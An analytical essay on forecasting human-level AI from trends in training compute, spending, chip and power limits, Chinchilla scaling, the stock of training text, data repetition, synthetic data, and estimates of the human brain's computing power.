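Growth has been steady since the slowdown. In 2024 Epoch AI tested its estimate of four to five times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, to March 2023, when GPT-4 was released. The projection was 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵. A forecast made in 2020 would have been less accurate, because the data up to then gave growth of 3.2 or 6.9 times a year, depending on which models the forecaster counted. Projections for GPT-4 would have ranged from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold difference over less than three years.

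Estimates for individual models become scarcer after that. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini Ultra, from the end of 2023, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov's estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 is based on the size of the clusters and assumptions about how the companies used them. Nobody has published a figure for any of the closed frontier models of 2026.

There are two indirect ways to guess the training compute. Epoch AI's trend has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would take GPT-3's compute to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov calculated that a site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026. The agreement is encouraging, but the first figure is an extrapolation and the second is what the site could do, so neither is evidence that a company has carried out such a run.

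### Power, chips and time

Whether growth at this pace can last until 2030 is the subject of Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, written in 2024. Continued fourfold yearly growth would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, 10,000 times GPT-4. For each possible obstacle, the study estimates the supply in 2030 and the largest run that it would allow:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
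|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Delays in passing signals between chips matter because a model learns from its data in batches, one after another, and adding chips cannot shorten a batch below the time those signals take. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible.

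The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needs 1,700 watts, so the whole run needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States used about 20 gigawatts on average when the study appeared.

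Later estimates are similar or higher. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects 9 gigawatts for the largest machine of 2030, according to a summary by Human Progress. A newer analysis by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI gives 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs. Electricity is cheap compared with the chips, so the difficulty is mostly how long it takes to get enough of it. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten, and new power plants in the US have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

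A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The bottlenecks in making these chips are high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the processors, joins them to the memory. Processor production is less of a constraint, since Nvidia's H100s would have taken up only about 5% of TSMC's relevant capacity in 2024. Epoch AI expected memory and packaging to limit growth in chip production to between 30% and 100% a year, and both were still the bottlenecks in 2025, according to its *Data Insights*.

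So far, construction is keeping up with the study's schedule. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so 20 million is 13 times as many. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a site would reach 20 million in early 2029. Meta's planned Hyperion site is expected to have 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies slower growth of about 2.2 times a year. A site would then reach 20 million in early 2030, still within the study's schedule.

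Fivefold annual growth in training compute looks harder to sustain, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. Longer runs and better use of the chips cover part of the gap. To cover the rest, the largest run's share of the world's new AI computing power has to rise by about 30% a year. That share has room to grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025.

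But runs cannot keep getting longer. Because better chips and methods keep appearing, a developer gains little from a run of more than about nine months. Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that length around 2027. After that, keeping training compute growing fivefold a year would require the largest run's share to rise by about 80% a year, or tenfold in four years. If runs stop getting longer and chips aren't built faster to compensate, training compute grows about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, even if spending keeps rising as before.

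### How long spending can keep rising

Nesov expects spending on training clusters to stop growing at its current rate before 2030. The cost of a leading cluster rose from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion for the Abilene site in 2026, growing by a factor of 2.35 each year. At that rate, a cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks will not happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

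The 2028 figure looks affordable for the largest technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about $180 billion per company, though it covers much more than training clusters. But the 2030 cluster alone would cost more than all four planned to spend in 2026. Their planned increase for 2026 was 77%, less than the roughly 120% annual growth in spending that training hardware has required.

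Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Investors don't know what a much larger cluster will earn, so they prefer to expand in steps and see the returns from each step before paying for the next. Each step takes longer than the last. A company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, but a data centre costing a few billion dollars takes one to two years to build, and $300 billion of computing may require new chip factories, which take four or five years. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase adds about a year, enough to delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035.

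These lead times are not fixed (xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days), and spending has not slowed yet. The delay estimate assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute was growing 2.2-fold a year. By November 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

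### When only price-performance is left

If spending stops rising and runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, apart from small gains in how well programs use them. The rate of price-performance then matters far more than it does today:

| Price-performance | Growth in training compute | Time for a tenfold increase | Time for a 2,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
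| Today's trend, with rising spending | 5 times a year | 1.4 years | 4.7 years |
| Doubles every 15 months | 1.74 times a year | 4.2 years | 14 years |
| Grows 49% a year | 1.49 times a year | 5.8 years | 19 years |
| Doubles every 2.46 years | 1.33 times a year | 8.2 years | 27 years |

Nesov estimates that training systems will scale up 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Assuming price-performance grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, he concludes that the next 2,000-fold increase will take 22 years, until about 2050.

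One reader replied that this is too slow, because the formula treats chip designers' profit margins as permanent. He preferred to multiply chip speed per unit area by the total chip area that factories produce. He guessed that, with spending nearly flat, speed per unit area would grow 1.2-fold a year and total area 1.3-fold, or 1.56-fold together, which shortens the 22 years to 17. Nesov answered that eliminating the margins could cut the cost of a cluster by at most about 60% and would save less than three years. Their disagreement is fairly small compared with the slowdown both expect, from growth of about 3.5 times a year to about 1.5 times.

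Another reader thought that AI progress would not visibly slow until two or three years after compute growth does, because companies need time to learn how to use the hardware they already have. If so, a slowdown in compute growth by 2029 would visibly slow AI progress in 2031 or 2032.

### Whether revenue can pay for more

The alternative view is that revenue from AI will be enough to fund its growth. The 2030 study notes that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so investors could justify spending trillions on machines that might take over even a fraction of that work. A $770 billion cluster that lasts four years costs a little under $200 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the world's wages, and AI could bring in that much long before it reaches human level.

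The study also said that investors would be persuaded if models like GPT-5 brought in more than $20 billion within a year of release. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, the company's annualized revenue was over $40 billion, according to The Business Times (2026) in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, although that figure includes everything OpenAI sells. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, likewise concluded that companies the size of today's technology giants could pay for very large further increases without government help. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, forecasts that all the main trends will continue until that year, and lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

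Revenue can probably postpone the slowdown for some years, but it cannot prevent it if the economy grows at close to its usual rate. If the largest cluster costs $25 billion in 2026 and that cost rises 2.2-fold a year, it will equal the world's wage bill in about 2036. The study's answer is that AI able to replace most human labour could make the economy grow ten or more times as fast. That may be true, but it does not help forecast when such AI will arrive, because the faster growth would begin only once such AI exists.

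The timing of the slowdown greatly affects a forecast. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year until 2030 and then 49% a year, the same rate as price-performance. If human-level AI needs ten times the compute of the largest run in 2030, it arrives in late 2035, instead of mid-2031 if fivefold growth had continued. If it needs a thousand times as much, it arrives in 2047 instead of 2034.

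## Working out how much training data is needed and how much exists

A bigger training run needs more data as well as more chips. To check the premise that enough data exists, a forecaster needs to compare the number of tokens required for a run of a given size with the number of tokens of usable text people have produced. On current trends, the number required will exceed the number available in about 2028. Developers have several ways to keep scaling up training after that, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

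### The Chinchilla scaling law

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best split by training over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. They then fitted a formula to the results:

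L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second term is the loss added by using a model too small to capture all the patterns in the language, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. A larger model shrinks the second term but not the third.

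The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot, and could not reproduce the fit. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the results too coarsely. The corrected formula is:

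L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

The formula can be applied to two models that used about the same compute, Gopher and Chinchilla:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from model size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it learned from. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test this idea. The difference in loss between the two models looks tiny, but Chinchilla got 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60% for Gopher.

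### From compute to tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to correct the weights, so training compute C is roughly 6ND. Because the two exponents in the formula are nearly equal, the best policy is to increase N and D at about the same rate. The best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives the data needed for any amount of compute:

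C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D², so D = √(C/0.3)

The need for data therefore grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, data has to grow 2.24-fold.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat larger than Nesov's estimate for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, needs about 41 trillion tokens and a model of 2 trillion parameters. A run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use 300 trillion tokens, a common estimate of all the text available. That is 54 times as much compute, which would take about 2.5 years to reach if compute grew fivefold each year.

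The date when text runs out is also fairly insensitive to the size of the stock. Because of the square root, twice as much text is enough for four times as much compute, which delays the date by only ten months if compute grows fivefold a year. The delay is three and a half years if compute grows 49% a year, as it might once spending levels off.

The date is more sensitive to the scaling law. With the uncorrected constants, the same run would need 94 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion, and the 300 trillion would run out after 1.3 years. An older law, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, implied that ten times the compute needed only 1.8 times the data. By that law, a developer starting from GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would need over 100 billion times GPT-3's compute before using 300 trillion, so a data shortage would not be a concern. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the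 difference partly to Kaplan's use of the same learning-rate schedule for all training runs, which made the shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

There is good reason to trust the newer law over the older one. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that later researchers have reproduced the result and found it robust to sizeable changes. But 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP is almost 50,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla, and Hoffmann and colleagues saw signs that at high compute budgets the best model was smaller than their trend implied, which would mean more data is needed. Besiroglu and colleagues, however, cite a study in which better text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter.

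### Small models and models that use only some of their parameters

The 20-to-1 rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not include the cost of using the model afterwards. Each token a model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a company with many users saves money by training a smaller model on more text than the rule calls for. Researchers call this overtraining. According to the survey, GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and Meta's Llama 3 8B on about 1,875.

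If developers use k times the standard ratio of tokens to parameters, the same compute requires √k times as much data, and the stock runs out at 1/k of the compute. At five times the standard ratio, a stock of 300 trillion tokens runs out at 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a year earlier than at the standard ratio. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was trained at more than 90 times the standard ratio, but heavy overtraining is expensive at the frontier. Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B implies about 16 trillion tokens, or 41 per parameter, which is only twice the standard ratio.

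Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which divide most of their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token and the 20-to-1 rule applies only to those in use, the data requirement stays the same. If the rule applies to all the parameters, the requirement rises by a factor of √8, and the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 115 trillion tokens. The true requirement is probably somewhere between the two, but the Chinchilla experiments don't show where because their models used every parameter for every token.

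### How much text people have written

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the supply in *Will we run out of data?* and revised it heavily in 2024. They used Google's index as a stand-in for the searchable web and put it at about 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. Combining these central values gives 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each value gives 510 trillion. The range is very wide, mostly because the number of pages could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

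Another method starts from the number of internet users, who uploaded an estimated 180 to 500 trillion tokens in 2024. Adding up each year's uploads gives a total for the whole web, including social networks and other places that search engines mostly cannot reach.

| Stock | Tokens (trillions) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Searchable web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
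| Images | 300 | – |
| Video | 1,350 | – |

Much web text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise useless for training. Villalobos and colleagues concluded from experiments with filtered datasets that developers can use between 10% and 40% of the searchable web after removing duplicates. Training on the same text several times is equivalent to training once on three to five times as much text. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives about 100 trillion usable tokens, equivalent to about 400 trillion with repetition.

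That is the paper's figure for what it calls the effective stock. In a summary with the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) give 300 trillion, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They assume there that repeating text multiplies the stock by two to five, which may explain the difference. In both estimates, only about a third or a quarter of the effective stock is distinct text.

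If dataset sizes keep growing as they have, a single training run will use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval), with a median of 2028. Overtraining by a factor of five brings this forward to 2027. With overtraining by a factor of 100, which could maximise profits under some assumptions about demand, the stock would have run out in 2025.

The first version of the study, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens as high-quality, roughly half of them from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also showed that repeating data during training does little harm, which raised it by a further factor of two to five. The web itself had hardly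 grown, by no more than 10% a year according to the study. Forecasters should expect more revisions of this kind. But with compute growing fivefold a year, even a tenfold increase in the stock of text would postpone the date it runs out by less than three years.

### How fast datasets have grown

The amount of data used to train notable AI systems has doubled every nine to ten months since 2010, or grown 2.3 to 2.5 times a year, according to Our World in Data. Villalobos and colleagues found that training data grew 2.4 times a year across about 80 language models. When compute grows fivefold a year, the square-root rule implies that data should grow 2.24 times a year. Both figures are close to that, so developers as a group seem to have followed the rule fairly well.

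However, the long-run trend for all AI systems is only a rough guide to the growth of text datasets. Our World in Data's *Datapoints used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) counts a token, a picture or a video clip as a data point, depending on the system, so there is no common unit. Our World in Data's article on scaling gives faster growth for language models alone, with datasets tripling every year.

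The companies that train the largest models mostly keep their dataset sizes secret. The largest dataset that Villalobos and colleagues could list was Llama 3's, with 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If datasets have grown 2.4 times a year since then, the largest would hold about 130 trillion tokens in late 2026. The square-root rule gives a similar figure of 100 trillion tokens for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size that Epoch AI's trend implies for the largest runs. If these extrapolations are right, the largest runs already need about as much text as the usable part of the searchable web contains, and their developers must be repeating text or adding other data.

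Researchers now tend to treat the shortage as already here. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) write, "Data, not compute, is the bottleneck." They mean good data, since they consider raw text abundant. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Elon Musk went further in January 2025, claiming that AI models had already exhausted all human-made data. Taken literally, his claim doesn't fit the numbers above, because the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for Musk's Grok 3 calls for about 32 trillion tokens, a third of the usable web. The claim may well have been true of the best sources.

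### Training on the same text again

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to find out what extra epochs are worth. In one comparison, a model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that read 178 billion different tokens once. They expressed the value of repetition as an equivalent amount of fresh text:

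D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times the original text.

By this formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this was too optimistic, since some of their models got worse after too many passes. Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of repeats and with the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens. To test the change, they used each formula to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then trained both models. Muennighoff's formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while Lovelace's gave 2.2 billion parameters and three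 passes. Lovelace's model predicted new text better, with a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 17.7 against 19.3.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared training runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text instead of relying on a fitted formula. A token's second reading was worth 87% to 102% as much as a new token. At 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of the repeats fell to half that of new tokens after about five and a half passes. At that point, the repeated text was worth about 3.3 times its size in fresh text, while Muennighoff's formula gives 4.9. Both figures fall within Villalobos and colleagues' range of two to five, and the difference between them moves the date when training text runs out by only about six months.

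Chai and Xiong also found that a fixed amount of text limits how much compute is useful. Loss stopped falling after five or six passes, and extra compute beyond that point made the model worse, whether they used it for a larger model or for more passes. If the same happened with 100 trillion distinct tokens, the largest useful run would be about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend in the largest runs would reach around 2028. That is a very long extrapolation, because Chai and Xiong calculated the limit only for 0.5 to 1.5 billion distinct tokens.

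Better training methods can probably push the limit back. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, makes it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Lovelace and colleagues cut the repetition penalty by about 70% by using ten times the standard weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues also randomly hid some of the input tokens, and estimated that this was equivalent to 1.3 times as much distinct text (*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, 2026). That postpones a shortage by about four months under the square-root rule.

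Weight decay also explains an apparently larger breakthrough. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, gained more from repeated data than ordinary models, which predict the next word. Xu and colleagues reproduced the advantage at the standard weight decay, where the loss was 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay for both, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so nearly all of the apparent advantage came from poorly tuned weight decay.

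Developers could also keep enlarging the model while holding the amount of text constant. In the Chinchilla formula, this shrinks the model-size term while the data term stays the same. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before progress levels off. I think this estimate is optimistic, because Xu and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula fits poorly when data is scarce, and that having too little text does more harm to larger models.

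### Filtering, code, images and video

Filtering improves a dataset's average quality but shrinks it, so it helps only up to a point. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues cite, keeping about 10% of the raw crawl gave the best results, and adding the rest was no better than repeating that 10%. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filters mainly help with noisy collections. Choosing text more cleverly has usually brought modest gains, comparable in one study to having 20% more data.

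Adding other kinds of data has helped more. When Muennighoff and colleagues filled half of a dataset with Python code, the model did about as well on ordinary language tasks as one trained on the same amount of data made up entirely of natural-language text. Adding code therefore doubled the useful data, but developers can do this only until they run out of code.

Adding images and video would delay the shortage by less than two years, even if each of their tokens were as useful as a token of text. By the estimates above, which assume about 30 tokens for each image or second of video, they hold more than three times as many tokens as the searchable web and would make the total supply 4.2 times as large. The count depends heavily on that assumption, since a finer encoding would produce more tokens from the same footage without necessarily helping a model learn more. There is some evidence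 that training on text together with other kinds of data helps with both. Scientific instruments produce far more data still, including millions of terabytes a year from genetics alone, but nobody has shown that much of it helps a model learn language or general reasoning.

A company could also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That would roughly double the usable text on the web and delay the shortage by about ten months. Paying people makes much more sense for small amounts of expert material.

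### Text written by models

Language models can produce text in any quantity. OpenAI's systems were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. The usual objection to training on this text is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in 2023. When each model is trained on the previous model's output, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation.

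When each model is trained only on documents written by the previous one, rare material disappears first. For example, suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case neither the successor nor any later model can learn it.

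The example assumes that developers throw away the human text after the first generation, which they have no reason to do. Several studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues found that keeping human text in the mixture reduces the damage. It is harder to determine whether model-written text adds anything the human text did not already provide.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested this by having models rewrite web pages in forms such as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of human text and had it rewrite that text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The new model beat the best model trained on the human text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. For the 3-billion-parameter model,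 repeating the human text stopped helping after three passes.

The rewriter had learned only from the same 5 billion tokens, so its rewrites added no new information. They evidently helped the new model learn more from each document, much as a student learns more from working through a chapter in several forms than from rereading it. This is good evidence that model-written text need not be harmful, but rewriting only makes repetition more effective and does not provide an unlimited supply of data. The experiment also covered only one generation of rewriting, whereas model collapse builds up over many.

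A second experiment used plentiful human text and rewrites from an outside model. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose with compute, from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 32% at 10²² FLOP. The results also show that a rewriter's ability does not limit the ability of models trained on its text. The model trained with 32% rewrites used a tenth of the rewriter's training compute and did better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 text collections, though slightly worse on average.

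### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Models can learn from their own output more directly when a computer can check it. In this form of reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or programming task, a program tests each answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. AlphaZero learned board games this way by playing against itself, and DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry entirely on computer-generated geometry problems and proofs. The objection about recycled text doesn't apply here because the checker supplies information that the model didn't have.

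The method avoids a shortage of text but needs compute, tasks and checkers. It can use a great deal of compute, because a pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information about an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Good checkers exist for mathematics, code and games. Villalobos and colleagues doubted in 2024 that the benefits would carry over to work that is hard to verify, such as ordinary writing. A later section on measured capability covers how far they have. Because of this method, counting web text understates the supply of training data in some subjects and gives little information about it in others.

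### Who may use the text

Estimates of how much text exists include text that developers may not be allowed to train on. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away, and many have done so since ChatGPT appeared. Shayne Longpre and colleagues studied the effect on C4, a widely used collection of web text. They reported in 2024 that, within a year, such requests had come to cover about 5% of all tokens in C4 and over 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of the collection.

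If developers obeyed all of these rules and the rest of the web were similar, losing 5% of the text would bring the shortage forward by about three weeks, and losing 45% by nine months. The restrictions matter more for quality, because the sites that shut crawlers out are disproportionately the good ones. (A robots.txt file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it.)

American courts have so far raised the price of data more than they have reduced the supply. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, which is small compared with the cost of a $25 billion training cluster. A ruling that forbade training on copyrighted text without permission would be far more serious, and other cases could still produce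 one. Cheddar reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google were already paying for some high-quality data by 2024.

Private messages and posts on closed platforms are the largest reserve of text, at about two quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. They don't expect that to happen, because it would seriously violate users' privacy, much of the text is of low quality, and it is split among competing companies.

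### Relevance as well as quantity

A token count doesn't measure how useful the text is for a particular task. Roberts and colleagues trained one model with 10²² FLOP on educational web pages alone and another, with the same compute, on a mixture in which 32% of the tokens came from rewrites by a model trained on a lot of code. The two did about equally well on Wikipedia articles, but on program code the first needed 1.11 bits to encode each byte and the second needed 0.69. The first model had enough text by the 20-to-1 rule, but too little of it helped with code.

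The same problem affects human-level AI, since much valuable work takes weeks or months and leaves few public records. The web has finished software, published papers and company reports, but much less of the process behind them, such as abandoned drafts, arguments in meetings and decisions to drop an approach after three weeks. Companies hold some records of this process privately, and nobody wrote the rest down.

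Adding the missing material would barely change an estimate of the data stock. Complete records of 10,000 long projects, at a million tokens each, would total 10 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the usable web. They might teach a model more about managing a long project than the next 10 trillion tokens of web pages, but the Chinchilla formula counts them the same as any other 10 billion tokens.

Models may learn such work without these records, by generalising from shorter tasks or by practising on longer ones. But practice is slow when results take months to arrive, and many projects have no automatic checker. Villalobos and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to learn from its own experience in the world to surpass human knowledge. They also think developers will probably overcome the shortage of text because they will have reason to spend so much money on it. That expectation is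 reasonable for text in general but weaker for long real-world work, because nobody has measured how much data such work requires or how much exists.

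## Choosing a compute threshold for human-level AI

Forecasters can use chip prices and data stocks to estimate how large a training run will be in a given year, but not how large it must be to produce human-level AI. The trend implies that the largest runs of 2026 use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and human-level AI might need three times as much or a trillion times as much. Forecasters have mostly set the threshold by matching the speed of the human brain, matching the compute that went into the brain's learning, or extending the scaling laws to the point where a model's writing would pass for a person's.

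### Matching the brain's speed

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec based his threshold on the brain's speed. He started with the retina because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain. He assumed that its job was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10⁹ calculations a second. He multiplied this by about 10,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10¹³. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and human-level AI to arrive, around 2010. Supercomputers had reached it by 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) acknowledges in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which is otherwise hostile to such forecasts.

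Both steps of the estimate are shaky. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. The scaling factor from retina to brain could be anything from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. With that range, Moravec's figure for the retina gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals more accurately need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, which gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

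Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, put more weight on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He guessed that learning and the brain's other chemical and electrical processes would not add much.

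Physics also suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting this to a limit on FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many bits the brain erases per useful operation, and Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), he concludes overall that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

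Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough, which is not necessarily the minimum. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. His estimate also assumes that someone has the right software.

Other people's estimates vary more widely. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* discusses one by Tim Dettmers, who put the brain at 10²¹ FLOP/s, considered even that too low, and thought that brain-level compute would stay out of reach for the rest of the century. Muehlhauser lists several results that AI Impacts had collected by 2015. By Moravec's method, hardware equal to a brain already cost about $3 an hour. Using estimates from a workshop on brain emulation (copying a brain's workings in software), AI Impacts calculated that AI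 might compete with a worker paid $100 an hour sometime between 2027 and 2055. Another estimate gave a date of about 2019, and a third gave a range of 2042 to 2087.

Better neuroscience may not narrow this range soon. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists had mapped the connections between them by 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations.

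### Running a mind and training one

The compute needed to run an existing mind, which estimates of the brain's speed address, is different from the training compute needed to produce one. ResNet-152, an image network that Carlsmith uses as an example, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The ratio is larger for language models. Training Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens took as much compute as having it read or write 4.2 trillion tokens.

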